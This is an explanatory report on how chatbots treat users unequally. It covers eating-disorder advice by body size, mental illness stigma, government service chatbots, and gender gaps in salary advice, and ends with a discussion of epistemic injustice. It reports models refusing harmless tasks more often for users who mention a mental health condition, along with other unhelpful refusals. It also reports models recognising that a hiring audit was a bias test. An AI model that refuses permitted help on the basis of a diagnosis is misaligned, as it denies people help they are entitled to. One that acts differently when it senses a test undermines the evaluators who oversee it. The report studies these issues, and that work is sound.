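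The models gave some users safer answers than others. Gemma's and GLM's answers to thin users scored about 15 points higher for safety than their answers to heavier users, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. Women got safer answers than men, and white users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under five points. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

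The score is supposed to measure whether an answer is safe for the person described, and by that standard the heavier users got worse advice. Some difference in the advice would be appropriate, because a low BMI is a good medical reason for extra caution, but someone with a high BMI who starves themselves also needs protection.

The grading is the weak point because Claude saw the biographies, so the same stereotype could have influenced its grades. A clinician gave the same grade as Claude in 74% of cases, and Claude underestimated the risk more often than it overestimated it. But the clinician graded only answers to questions without a biography, so this check doesn't test whether Claude graded thin and heavy users alike. The large gap by body size is still fairly strong evidence because it appeared in all three models. The smaller gaps by race and gender are less certain.

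### Stigma toward particular mental illnesses

Models also respond differently to different mental illnesses. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave five models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary worries. They then asked the models questions from a US survey on public attitudes, such as how willing they would be to have the person live next door.

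Across all questions, GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time, but no model gave such answers about the person with ordinary worries. Answers from four of the five models showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. All five models always answered that they would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

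A chatbot has no family or neighbors, and the researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how it treats a user. Their second experiment tested this more directly by sending the models messages that showed signs of a particular problem and checking whether the replies followed clinical guidelines. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When a message said that the writer was dead, none of the models told the writer they were alive. Responses to suicidal thoughts were appropriate about 80% of the time, and responses to mania almost always were. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages. With only two messages per problem, the differences between illnesses are rough, but they suggest that someone with delusions may get much less protection than someone with mania.

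These models are now old. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey on eight newer models, added four conditions and examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatizing final answers, but their reasoning did not improve in the same way. In one case, a model accepted a woman with depression as a possible in-law because her illness was treatable, which implies that an untreatable illness would be a good reason to reject her.

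Some of what the study counts as stigma is debatable. The researchers described a man with an eating disorder who weighs himself most mornings and avoids dinners with friends. When a model wrote that he "shows signs of an eating disorder", they marked this as moderate stigma because it ignored the fashion for "clean eating", which might make his habits normal. But the eating disorder study shows why a model needs to notice such signs. A model could look prejudiced in one test for recognizing illness early and unsafe in another for missing it. The retest also used Claude Opus 4.5 as both a subject and the judge, and BetterHelp, which sells therapy, funded it.

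Wording is another problem for people with addictions. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* describes research in which models often used labels such as "addict", especially when the user had written them first. The models used respectful terms more reliably for depression and anxiety. Some people prefer a chatbot to a therapist partly because they fear stigma. But *Disclosure is not destigmatization* argues that a chatbot can make it easier to talk about an illness while reinforcing prejudice against it.

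### When protection means refusal

A chatbot can protect a vulnerable user by changing its answer or refusing to answer. A benchmark by In and colleagues tests refusal, pairing 1,507 requests with users for whom an answer would supposedly be dangerous because of a medical condition or a criminal record. On average, 18 models from 2024 or earlier refused 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%. When the researchers had it list what could harm the user before responding, its score rose to 83.5%, and it also became slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. Most other models improved much less or not at all.

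However, refusing more requests doesn't always protect people better. By this benchmark's standard, a model should refuse to order margarita ingredients for someone with depression, or to tell someone once convicted of arson how to start a fire quickly, even though that person may be going camping. These people could reasonably object to being judged by a diagnosis or an old conviction. The benchmark also measures helpfulness only with ordinary users, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every request from people with a medical condition or a criminal record and helping everyone else.

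Newer models sometimes refuse too much. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models would carry out tasks for users with different biographies. When a biography mentioned a mental health condition, models tended to refuse harmful tasks more often, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. If the condition has nothing to do with the task, this is unequal treatment, and the person loses help that others would get.

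Refusals themselves can also hurt users. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who use chatbots for mental health support said they felt invalidated when the system misunderstood their intentions. One said that ChatGPT had begun to steer conversations away from religious practices important to their wellbeing. Both users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing.

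### The price of a protective profile

A chatbot can only protect people according to their circumstances if it has information about those circumstances. For the users most at risk, that could mean a record of their illnesses, medicines, debts and past abuse. A leak would also harm these users most. Someone could lose their job if an employer saw a note about a suicide attempt, whereas a note about intestinal surgery might only be embarrassing. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed 101 articles on mental health chatbots and found that privacy was the most common concern, raised in 62 of them, while justice was raised in 41.

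The two concerns overlap because people with the most to fear from exposure have the strongest reason to say nothing. A nurse with an addiction, for example, may leave out the fact that would make the advice safer. Safeguards based on user profiles would then work best for people who risk little by being open. Disclosure could also backfire if it made chatbots refuse more often.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that profiles could stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control. But keeping the profile on a phone does not protect someone whose partner can unlock the phone. If a profile expires, the system might lose the record of a surgery that still makes heavy lifting dangerous years later. User control helps only if people understand what the system has stored and what deleting it would do.

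A chatbot can protect some users without storing a profile of them. Before suggesting heavy lifting, it could ask about past operations, use the reply and then delete it. It could also give everyone the same warning, although this makes answers longer and people may stop reading warnings that rarely apply to them. Neither approach works well for users who don't recognize that they are ill, which is common with eating disorders. A chatbot can protect these users only by detecting signs of danger in their messages, which the three models in the eating disorder study often failed to do.

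## Do chatbots for public services, legal questions and work treat groups unequally?

Chatbots do treat groups unequally in advice about pay, where several recent models suggested lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men. There is much less evidence about public services and the law. Most of it comes from reporters who tried some questions or from agencies that tested their own chatbots, and these tests seldom compare groups of users.

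### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules, as part of MyCity, a project to overhaul the city's digital services. Reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024 and got wrong answers about housing and labor law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which are federal rent subsidies for people on low incomes. It also told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal, and told businesses they could refuse cash, which a city law has forbidden since 2020.

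Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but defended the city's decision to keep it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city later improved some answers, apparently limited the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down.

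A mistake about vouchers harms only people who have vouchers, because a landlord who believes the mistake turns them away and still considers everyone else. The impact is unequal even though nothing suggests that the chatbot gave different landlords different answers. The people harmed never used the chatbot, so the warning about legal advice didn't help them, since only the landlord saw it. The mistake about cash would mainly affect people without a bank card.

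The reporters showed that the chatbot gave these answers, but they did not measure a disparity between groups. They also did not estimate how often the mistakes occurred, and The Markup's account identifies no tenant who lost an apartment because of one.

### America.gov

The US government launched a much broader chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). Users don't need an account, and they can upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. The site can't file applications yet, but the government plans to add this in 2027.

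Journalists mostly tested whether the US government's new chatbot would contradict President Trump. On launch day, Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked it whether grocery prices had fallen sharply, as Trump claimed. The chatbot correctly said in the morning that they hadn't, refused to answer in the afternoon, and was taking such questions again by the evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) also described new refusals after the launch. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both right and wrong answers.

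None of this shows that America.gov serves one group worse than another. No one seems to have published a test comparing its service by language or disability yet, and there may be none by literacy either. The voice feature works in English, Spanish and French, so someone who speaks only Vietnamese has to type, which is hard for people who can't write well.

Because the answers changed, a comparison between languages could also easily mislead. If a tester had asked a question in English on the first morning and in Spanish that afternoon, the refusal would have looked like discrimination against Spanish speakers. A fair test would have to alternate between the languages and repeat each question.

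### Benefits, immigration and voting in other languages

Canada has published one of the few measured comparisons of a chatbot's performance in different languages. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that uses only government websites. In the first, experts checked the answers to 800 questions and found that 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones were accurate. In the third, the figures were 96.9% and 96.1%. These are the government's own evaluations, but they are good evidence that a chatbot can serve two languages almost equally well.

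The results for other languages are much less certain. In the first trial, 8.4% of questions came in 19 other languages, and the answers were less accurate. The office then improved the system, which translates a question into English and translates the answer back. In the second trial, the office scored 94 answers in 22 unofficial languages and found roughly the same spread of scores as in English and French, but this was only about four answers per language. Even for all 22 languages together, if five of the 94 answers were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 12%. This uncertainty matters especially for immigrants, since questions about immigration, visas and work permits were the most common in both trials.

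Britain has tested its chatbot on more people but published no results by group. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. An average can hide a large gap between groups. If a group that asked 5% of the questions got accurate answers only 60% of the time, and everyone else did so almost 92% of the time, the overall figure would still be 90%.

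GOV.UK Chat also failed to answer some people because of how they phrased their questions. The developers changed it to ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. This should help people who don't know the official terms, but only if they notice the follow-up question. In Canada, some users apparently didn't scroll down far enough to see such a question.

General-purpose chatbots pose another problem for people who have difficulty reading. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, found them mostly accurate on public services but sometimes badly wrong. Its study used more than 22,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Some models buried the relevant facts in long answers. When researchers made the models give shorter answers, accuracy dropped, so people who most need a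 short answer may get a less reliable one. The study did not show this directly, because it did not test readers.

Even the best models make many mistakes about some benefits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether models can help people with SNAP, the US food assistance program, and the top model scored 77% in October. These mistakes only harm people who need food assistance, who may miss a month of groceries as a result.

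Chatbots have also been unreliable on elections. Fortune (2024) described a test in which Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers about voting wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four major chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news, and that almost 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The tests differ too much to show a trend, and we can't tell from either figure whether people who ask in Spanish or Chinese get worse answers. New citizens and first-time voters would probably be the least able to spot a wrong deadline.

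### Access for disabled people

Even an accurate chatbot doesn't help people who can't operate it. A blind user, for instance, needs one that works with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. There is little public evidence on how well government chatbots meet such needs, but there is some on government technology in general.

US law requires federal agencies to make their websites and forms accessible. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office anonymously reported accessibility problems to 23 agencies for *Federal Accessibility*, published in November 2026, and only 14 agencies fixed them. The auditors also examined how three departments test new technology. The housing department, which funds Section 8 vouchers, had paused some of this work for lack of staff, and the agriculture department, which runs SNAP, had an outdated policy. These findings aren't about chatbots,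 but an agency that doesn't reliably check its web pages may not check a chatbot either.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said that a new AI phone tool made it "near impossible" to get a sign language interpreter or translator from the Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits. Warren opposes the system, and nobody seems to have published figures that would confirm or refute her claim.

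### When an office replaces staff with a chatbot

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call to the agency's phone chatbot by John McGing, a former Social Security employee. He wanted to know how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later demand back. The chatbot gave generic information no matter what he said, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only after the system seemed to malfunction. This is a single case, but a caller without McGing's knowledge of the agency might have given up or accepted the generic answer.

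The agency said in July 2025 that the chatbot was handling nearly 41% of calls, but that figure doesn't show how many callers got what they needed. About 6,200 employees had recently left the agency. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, argued that automation serves people efficiently and relieves busy local offices. Former officials said the previous administration had tested such a chatbot and decided it wasn't ready. The agency had also stopped publishing some of its waiting times, so outsiders could not easily tell whether people who needed a human were waiting longer.

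A chatbot that answers each question equally well for everyone can still leave some groups more dependent on human staff. In an invented example, a chatbot resolves 90% of simple questions and 30% of complicated ones. In one group, 20% of users have a complicated question, so 22% still need a member of staff. In another, perhaps because many people combine disability payments with part-time work, 60% have a complicated question and 46% still need a member of staff. If the office then cuts its staff, users in the second group are more than twice as likely to face the longer wait.

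But a chatbot could also shorten the wait for staff by answering simple questions. In Canada's first trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office, though these people chose to respond and may not represent all users. People with complicated cases benefit only if the office keeps enough staff to help them and has a way to transfer them from the chatbot. GOV.UK Chat's developers found that some users wanted an adviser who could see their records. The pilots did not offer a handover to an adviser, but the developers are working on one.

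The person who asked usually bears the consequences of a wrong answer. If a chatbot misstates an income limit, a claimant may be overpaid and have to return the excess after spending it. Delays also cause hardship. KFF Health News cites a survey in which more than a third of Social Security recipients said they could not afford necessities such as food or housing without their benefits.

Wrong advice can also be harder to contest than a wrong decision. When an agency turns someone down, they normally get a notice and can appeal, although this may be slow. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that people wrongly denied benefits can go months without money, and that developers don't have to explain how their systems work. But if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify and they never apply, there is no decision to appeal, and they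 may not have a copy of the conversation. Canada's chatbot displays an identification number with each chat, which could help a user prove what it told them, though it's unclear how much legal weight that would carry.

Some agencies have gone further and let AI systems process claims. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state that claimed its system had learned all the eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog within a month. They see such projects as hasty fixes for agencies that have lacked staff and modern tools for decades.

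Another option is to give the chatbot to caseworkers, who can question an answer before the client relies on it. Nava, a technology company, built one that cites its sources and translates, and tested AI-generated answers in a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers. Wrong answers can mislead caseworkers too, so Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, set out to measure how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of caseworkers' guidance. Clients can still turn to a person under this arrangement, but it saves less money than replacing the caseworker.

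### Advice about people with different names

Researchers have measured unequal treatment more directly in advice about money and work. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for a number in five kinds of situation: what to offer for a bicycle, car or house, what salary to offer a new employee, an athlete's draft position, and someone's chances of winning an election or a chess match. They wrote 42 versions of these questions, combined each with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses.

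Results were generally best for names associated with white men and worst for names associated with Black women. Several other models showed similar patterns, and the gaps did not come from a few unusual names. As in the MyCity case, the person who loses out is often someone other than the user. A buyer who asks what to offer a seller named Washington may be pleased with a low figure, and the seller won't know that a chatbot suggested it.

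The gaps depended on the information given to the model. Descriptive details, such as a car's make and year, sometimes narrowed them and sometimes widened them. A relevant number, such as the car's estimated value, removed the gap in most situations. For hiring, the number was the person's previous salary, which could equalize the offers for two people who had earned the same. But if discrimination had already lowered one person's pay, the model would also suggest a lower offer for that person's next job.

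### Salary advice for women and men

When users ask for advice about their own pay, the unequal treatment affects the users themselves. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tested this by giving models a user's persona and asking what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields, all in Denver. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a larger test on newer models and also looked at the rest of the job offer.

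Their first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests from marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants. The users stated their gender and were otherwise alike. The models suggested $2,408 more to men on average. In the second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, only names and pronouns signaled gender. Across 80,000 requests, all four models (Llama 3.3, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) suggested higher salaries to men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average of $5,820 is a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

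Even the smallest gap, $1,594, could add up. If a woman asked for and received that much less than a man, and both then got 3% raises every year, she would earn about $18,300 less over ten years. But employers often don't agree to what people request, and the experiments did not follow any real negotiations.

The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate, and their priorities differed by gender:

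| Term of employment | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

*Above 1, the models gave the term more priority for women; below 1, for men (Born and colleagues).*

The researchers asked 500 US adults which of these terms they associated with a traditional breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The models' priorities closely followed the same division, although the users had told them nothing about children or preferences. Many women want flexible hours, and some would welcome this advice, but a father who wanted parental leave was less likely to see it near the top of his list. A woman would also find it hard to notice that her list was missing something, because she would never see the man's list.

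### Why newer hiring tests found no racial gap

The salary results seem to conflict with Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the name audit mentioned earlier, which found no significant differences between groups. The researchers tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, which could easily be chance, and rated them about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale.

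The order in which applications were listed affected the ranking at least as much as race did. Applicants at the top of a list of four gained about a tenth of a place. This advantage is small, but if an employer pasted in applications alphabetically, it would always go to applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

After the models compared identical applications under different names, the researchers asked what the request was for, and 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore disguised the ranking test by mixing applicants of different quality, and only 2% of the answers then mentioned fairness. They still found no significant racial gap, although in lending and triage the disguised test was too imprecise to rule out a small one. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the pilot study that supplied the applications, found significant differences in four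 of 34 comparisons. It did not cover disability, age or national origin.

These studies tested different things, so both sets of results could be right. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models complete applications, asked for decisions about the applicants, and mainly compared results by race. Born and colleagues asked models to advise users and compared the advice by gender, and their first experiment deliberately said little about the candidate. A model with little information has to choose a salary from a wide range, so stereotypes can influence its answer more. Salinas and colleagues' finding about numbers supports this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same current models both tasks. Names are a weak cue, and a model that ignores them may still react to an applicant's dialect.

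If the explanation is right, users could protect themselves by including the employer's published pay range in the question. This would help less with the other terms, because employers increasingly publish salaries but rarely publish how much equity, travel or leadership experience they give to people in the same job.

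## Can a chatbot wrong someone as a speaker and knower?

A chatbot can probably wrong someone as a speaker and knower, but in the clearest cases people commit the wrong and the software only contributes. For instance, a clinician might believe a computer's assessment over the patient's account, or a company might design a support service without asking its users what they need. It is much less clear whether a chatbot can commit such a wrong by itself. Most work on this question is philosophical, and researchers have tested few of its claims.

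### What epistemic injustice is

The philosopher Miranda Fricker popularized the term "epistemic injustice" in a 2007 book, in which she described two forms of it.

In testimonial injustice, as Fricker defines it, a listener gives someone too little credibility because of a prejudice about who they are. A listener who doubts a speaker for a good reason, or through an honest mistake, does not commit it. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, give the example of Flint, Michigan, which decided in 2013 to take its water from a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discolored and smelled of sewage, but officials kept dismissing them until academic researchers found dangerous levels of lead.

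Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain an experience because their society lacks an adequate concept for it, and their group has had little say in which concepts everyone shares. Before doctors recognized postpartum depression, a new mother in despair might have concluded that she was a bad mother.

Other philosophers have described further forms. Kristie Dotson uses "testimonial smothering" for cases in which people hold back what they know because they expect the listener not to understand it. A man whose last two doctors dismissed his panic attacks may tell the third only about his sore throat. Christopher Hookway's "participatory injustice" excludes people from a shared inquiry, even if others believe the facts they report. In his example, a teacher answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question meant as a contribution to the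 discussion.

### When a clinician believes the machine

De Proost and Pozzi (2023), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, apply these ideas to chatbots in psychotherapy. Their argument about credibility runs roughly as follows:

1. A chatbot can analyze more data than any person, so its assessment seems authoritative.
2. If the assessment conflicts with what the patient says, a clinician who joins later may believe the chatbot.
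3. The patient then gets less credibility than they deserve.
4. Patients who expect this may stop sharing their experiences, including thoughts of suicide.

This is a reasonable warning, but it isn't always unfair for a clinician to believe a chatbot over a patient. If a patient insists that they sleep eight hours a night and the chatbot's log shows them writing to it until dawn, the clinician has good reason to doubt them. Fricker's definition also requires prejudice against someone's identity, and a clinician who trusts the software over every patient is careless but not prejudiced in this way. It would be testimonial injustice if the clinician overruled the software only for patients of a favored group, or if the software's assessment reflected a prejudice.

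The best-documented case of this kind involves NarxCare, a US system that is not a chatbot. It scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, and doctors see the score when deciding whether to prescribe painkillers. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, cite research suggesting that the score can rise if a patient has a criminal record, has experienced sexual assault or travels far to a pharmacy, as people in rural areas often must. In one study they cite, a fifth of the patients flagged for apparently collecting prescriptions from several doctors had cancer. They also describe a hospital that discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score, without letting her explain. Her record had wrongly included her pet's medication.

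The clinician is partly to blame here, since software cannot discharge anybody. But according to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, doctors who prescribe opioids despite a high score risk legal liability and could lose their license. The institution has made it risky to believe the patient, so much of the blame belongs to whoever set those rules. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that clinicians can be victims too, because the system leaves little room for their expertise.

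"Meaningful human control" is the idea that an AI system and the organization around it should respond to the reasons of the people involved. A patient's reasons can't influence a decision if nobody lets the patient state them. On this view, having a doctor approve each decision isn't enough for human control if the doctor can't safely act on what the patient says.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on how clinics use them. The closest parallel would be a chatbot that interviews patients and sends the doctor a summary with a risk rating. When someone uses a chatbot alone at home, there is no clinician to mislead, but the user may come to distrust their own judgment. Patients' accounts also matter more in some fields of medicine than in others. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept, for example, that these accounts may play only a minor role in radiology.

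Some apps look for signs of depression in data such as a person's messages, voice and location, without asking for the person's own account. *Detecting your depression with your smartphone* (Faissner, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) examines epistemic injustice in these apps. Such an app can produce a result before the person has said how they feel, so their account may come in only as an objection to that result.

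### Experiences that fit no category

De Proost and Pozzi's other argument concerns concepts:

1. A chatbot can respond properly only to experiences that fit the categories built into it.
2. The experiences of marginalized groups are less likely to fit, because these groups appear less often in the training data.
3. The chatbot therefore fails to acknowledge some of their experiences, and a clinician who relies on it may miss them too.
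4. This leaves the patients less able to understand what they are going through or explain it to others.

The claim about built-in categories applies to older, scripted chatbots. If a bot offers only "anxious", "sad" and "angry", someone who feels grief as a heat in the chest can't tell it so. A current language model accepts any description and can discuss ideas that no developer listed in advance, so the argument no longer works as it stands.

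A weaker version may still work, because a model can have a concept and rarely use it. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025), a paper on chatbots for psychiatric patients, points out that models write likely continuations of a text. A reply that suits most people who write a certain sentence may not suit someone whose experience is unusual. Models are less accurate on illnesses described in patients' own words, which fits this concern. But a wrong answer is a hermeneutical injustice only if people end up less able to make sense of their lives.

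In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) argues that this could happen to whole cultures. The Akan people of Ghana use concepts with no direct Western equivalent, such as *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four general questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts, although language models can define them on request. Mollema fears that such concepts will fall out of use if people increasingly learn from chatbots. He calls this "generative hermeneutical erasure".

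One objection is that people everywhere share many ideas. Drivers in Accra and Amsterdam, for example, both know what an "E" on the fuel gauge means. Mollema replies that shared ideas are safe because they are common in the training text, while ideas found in only one culture are at risk. This is a good reply, but four questions that gave no hint of the user's background can't show that anything is disappearing. Mollema himself doesn't think a chatbot should use Akan concepts by default. The evidence would be stronger if the model still ignored these concepts when a user wrote in Twi, an Akan language, or had already mentioned them.

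Chatbots could also reduce hermeneutical injustice. Kay and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer people new interpretations of their experiences or find similar stories from history, which might especially help someone who is cut off from their community. A new mother who has never heard of postpartum depression can describe her symptoms to a chatbot and learn the term. This works only if somebody has already developed the concept. When no concept exists yet, people have usually had to develop one together, and Kay and colleagues don't think a chatbot can replace that.

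### Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees

In March 2016 the Silicon Valley company X2AI launched Karim, an Arabic-language chatbot that offered emotional support to Syrian refugees in Lebanon through text messages and Facebook Messenger. The company piloted it with about 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees. Karim was a version of Tess, a chatbot that supplements human therapy for Americans with anxiety or mild depression. But no professional supervised Karim's conversations, and the company presented it as a "friend", not a therapist.

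Pozzi and De Proost (2024), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, argue that Karim exposed refugees to participatory injustice. Their argument has four main steps:

1. In good therapy, patients don't just exchange information. They ask questions, form ideas about themselves and revise old beliefs.
2. Karim left little room for this, and its developers treated refugees as test subjects instead of contributors.
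3. A stereotyped view of what refugees could contribute lay behind this treatment.
4. Excluding people from an inquiry because of a stereotype is participatory injustice.

The description of therapy is convincing, but the claims about Karim rest on little direct evidence. Pozzi and De Proost don't analyze any of Karim's conversations. They quote an interviewee from another researcher's work who said that chatbots for refugees only push out information, but the interviewee was speaking about such chatbots in general. Karim's developers did give a few Syrians a narrow role in the project, hiring them to adapt Karim to the Damascus dialect after automatic translation had caused problems.

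The claim about stereotypes is the weakest, and Pozzi and De Proost make it cautiously, writing that the treatment "could be based upon" such a view. A company in a hurry might have adapted its American product the same way for any group. If so, the refugees still had too little say, but not because of prejudice. Pozzi and De Proost acknowledge that their analysis is purely conceptual and that nobody has tested Karim empirically. The case therefore shows how a support chatbot could exclude its users, but not that Karim's users felt excluded or were harmed.

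Supporters of such chatbots point out that there are far too few therapists. The world has about four psychiatrists for every 100,000 people, and many poorer countries have far fewer. Pozzi and De Proost accept that this shortage is a problem of distributive justice but argue that solving it does not justify creating new epistemic injustices.

Taken literally, this is a very demanding principle. A refugee with neither a therapist nor a chatbot is also excluded from the kind of inquiry that therapy offers, so taking Karim away would not let them take part in it. Pozzi and De Proost's better argument is that a chatbot that doesn't let people participate is unlikely to work as therapy. In that case it wouldn't fix the distribution of care either, and there would be no trade-off to debate. But this is a prediction about patients' health that only a trial could confirm.

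They also don't want to abandon support chatbots altogether. They propose that designers treat participation as a basic human capability, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and look for what might stop users from exercising it. For Karim, they name two assumptions as obstacles: that refugees are there to receive information rather than take an active part in the conversation, and that a Western style of therapy suits Syrians who have fled a war.

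### Can a machine be a hearer?

Testimonial injustice requires a listener who fails to believe a speaker. A language model only predicts text, so it might not believe or disbelieve anyone, let alone hold a prejudice. *Equity Bias* (2026) nevertheless states that AI systems commit testimonial injustice.

Pozzi and De Proost are more careful. They note that many philosophers think only persons can give testimony, and they doubt that chatbots can, because chatbots lack moral character and well-being. This is one reason they focus on participatory injustice. Giving testimony isn't the same as receiving it, but anyone who thinks a chatbot can't testify because it lacks these things will probably also deny that it can listen.

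One answer to the objection focuses on what the software does with people's words. Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers" because they classify and summarize information without understanding it. Suppose a triage chatbot rates the same report of chest pain as less urgent when the patient writes in African American English. The patient loses credibility in practice, whatever the software believes, if anything. The audits of dialect prejudice found that models associate this dialect with negative traits, but they did not test whether models treat its speakers' reports as less credible.

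But this answer may apply too widely. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, are less accurate on dark skin. That is unfair to patients with dark skin, but nobody would say that the oximeter disbelieves them. An important difference is that a chatbot responds to what people say. Whether that makes it a hearer seems to depend on how much of ordinary listening one thinks a hearer must do, and more data about chatbots won't settle that question.

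Kay and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the hearers in their account are human. In ordinary testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility, whereas in their version people give the software too much and so believe it over the group it discredits. They cite a test from January 2023 in which the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write 100 false stories. ChatGPT wrote 80 of them, including one claiming that the grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. If readers believed this, they would dismiss the families' accounts. NewsGuard asked an old model for falsehoods, so the test does not show how often ordinary users come across them.

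This account works well for public claims about a group but less well for private chats. If no other person reads the chat or acts on it, it seems more accurate to say that the developers failed the user than that the chatbot disbelieved them. Hermeneutical injustice doesn't raise the same difficulty, because it comes from gaps in shared concepts and doesn't require a prejudiced listener.

Kay and colleagues distinguish four ways in which generative AI can cause epistemic injustice:

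- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** the system repeats prejudices from its training data, as in the Parkland example.
- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people deliberately use the system to discredit a group, for example with racist fake images.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** the system misrepresents a group's experience. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, showed Aztec warriors and Spanish conquistadors smiling together for a selfie.
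- **Access injustice:** the system gives some groups worse information. GPT-3.5 reported more deaths from Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew.

The last of these stretches Fricker's idea. Someone who gets a wrong death toll has been misinformed, but doesn't necessarily lack a concept for their own experience. "Quality-of-service harm" describes the problem at least as well. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) similarly treats mistranslations from less dominant languages as a form of testimonial injustice. If every gap in accuracy counts as epistemic injustice, the term adds little to ordinary talk of bias. It is more useful for complaints that accuracy scores don't capture, such as when a patient says the doctor read the chatbot's summary and never asked about the pain.

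### Do people say more to a machine, or less?

De Proost and Pozzi worry that chatbots will make people fall silent, but some people may be more open with a machine because it won't judge them. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues mention a small study in which people who thought they were talking to a computer opened up more.

For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI. Seventeen identified with at least one minority or marginalized group. The researchers used the example of DAISY, a hospital triage system they had helped develop, which asks emergency patients about their symptoms on a tablet. One participant expected less judgment from a machine than from a human, and another already kept certain things from doctors for fear of being judged. But others worried that the system would dismiss them because of their accent or find their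 stories less credible. One thought it would be harder to argue their case with a robot than with a person.

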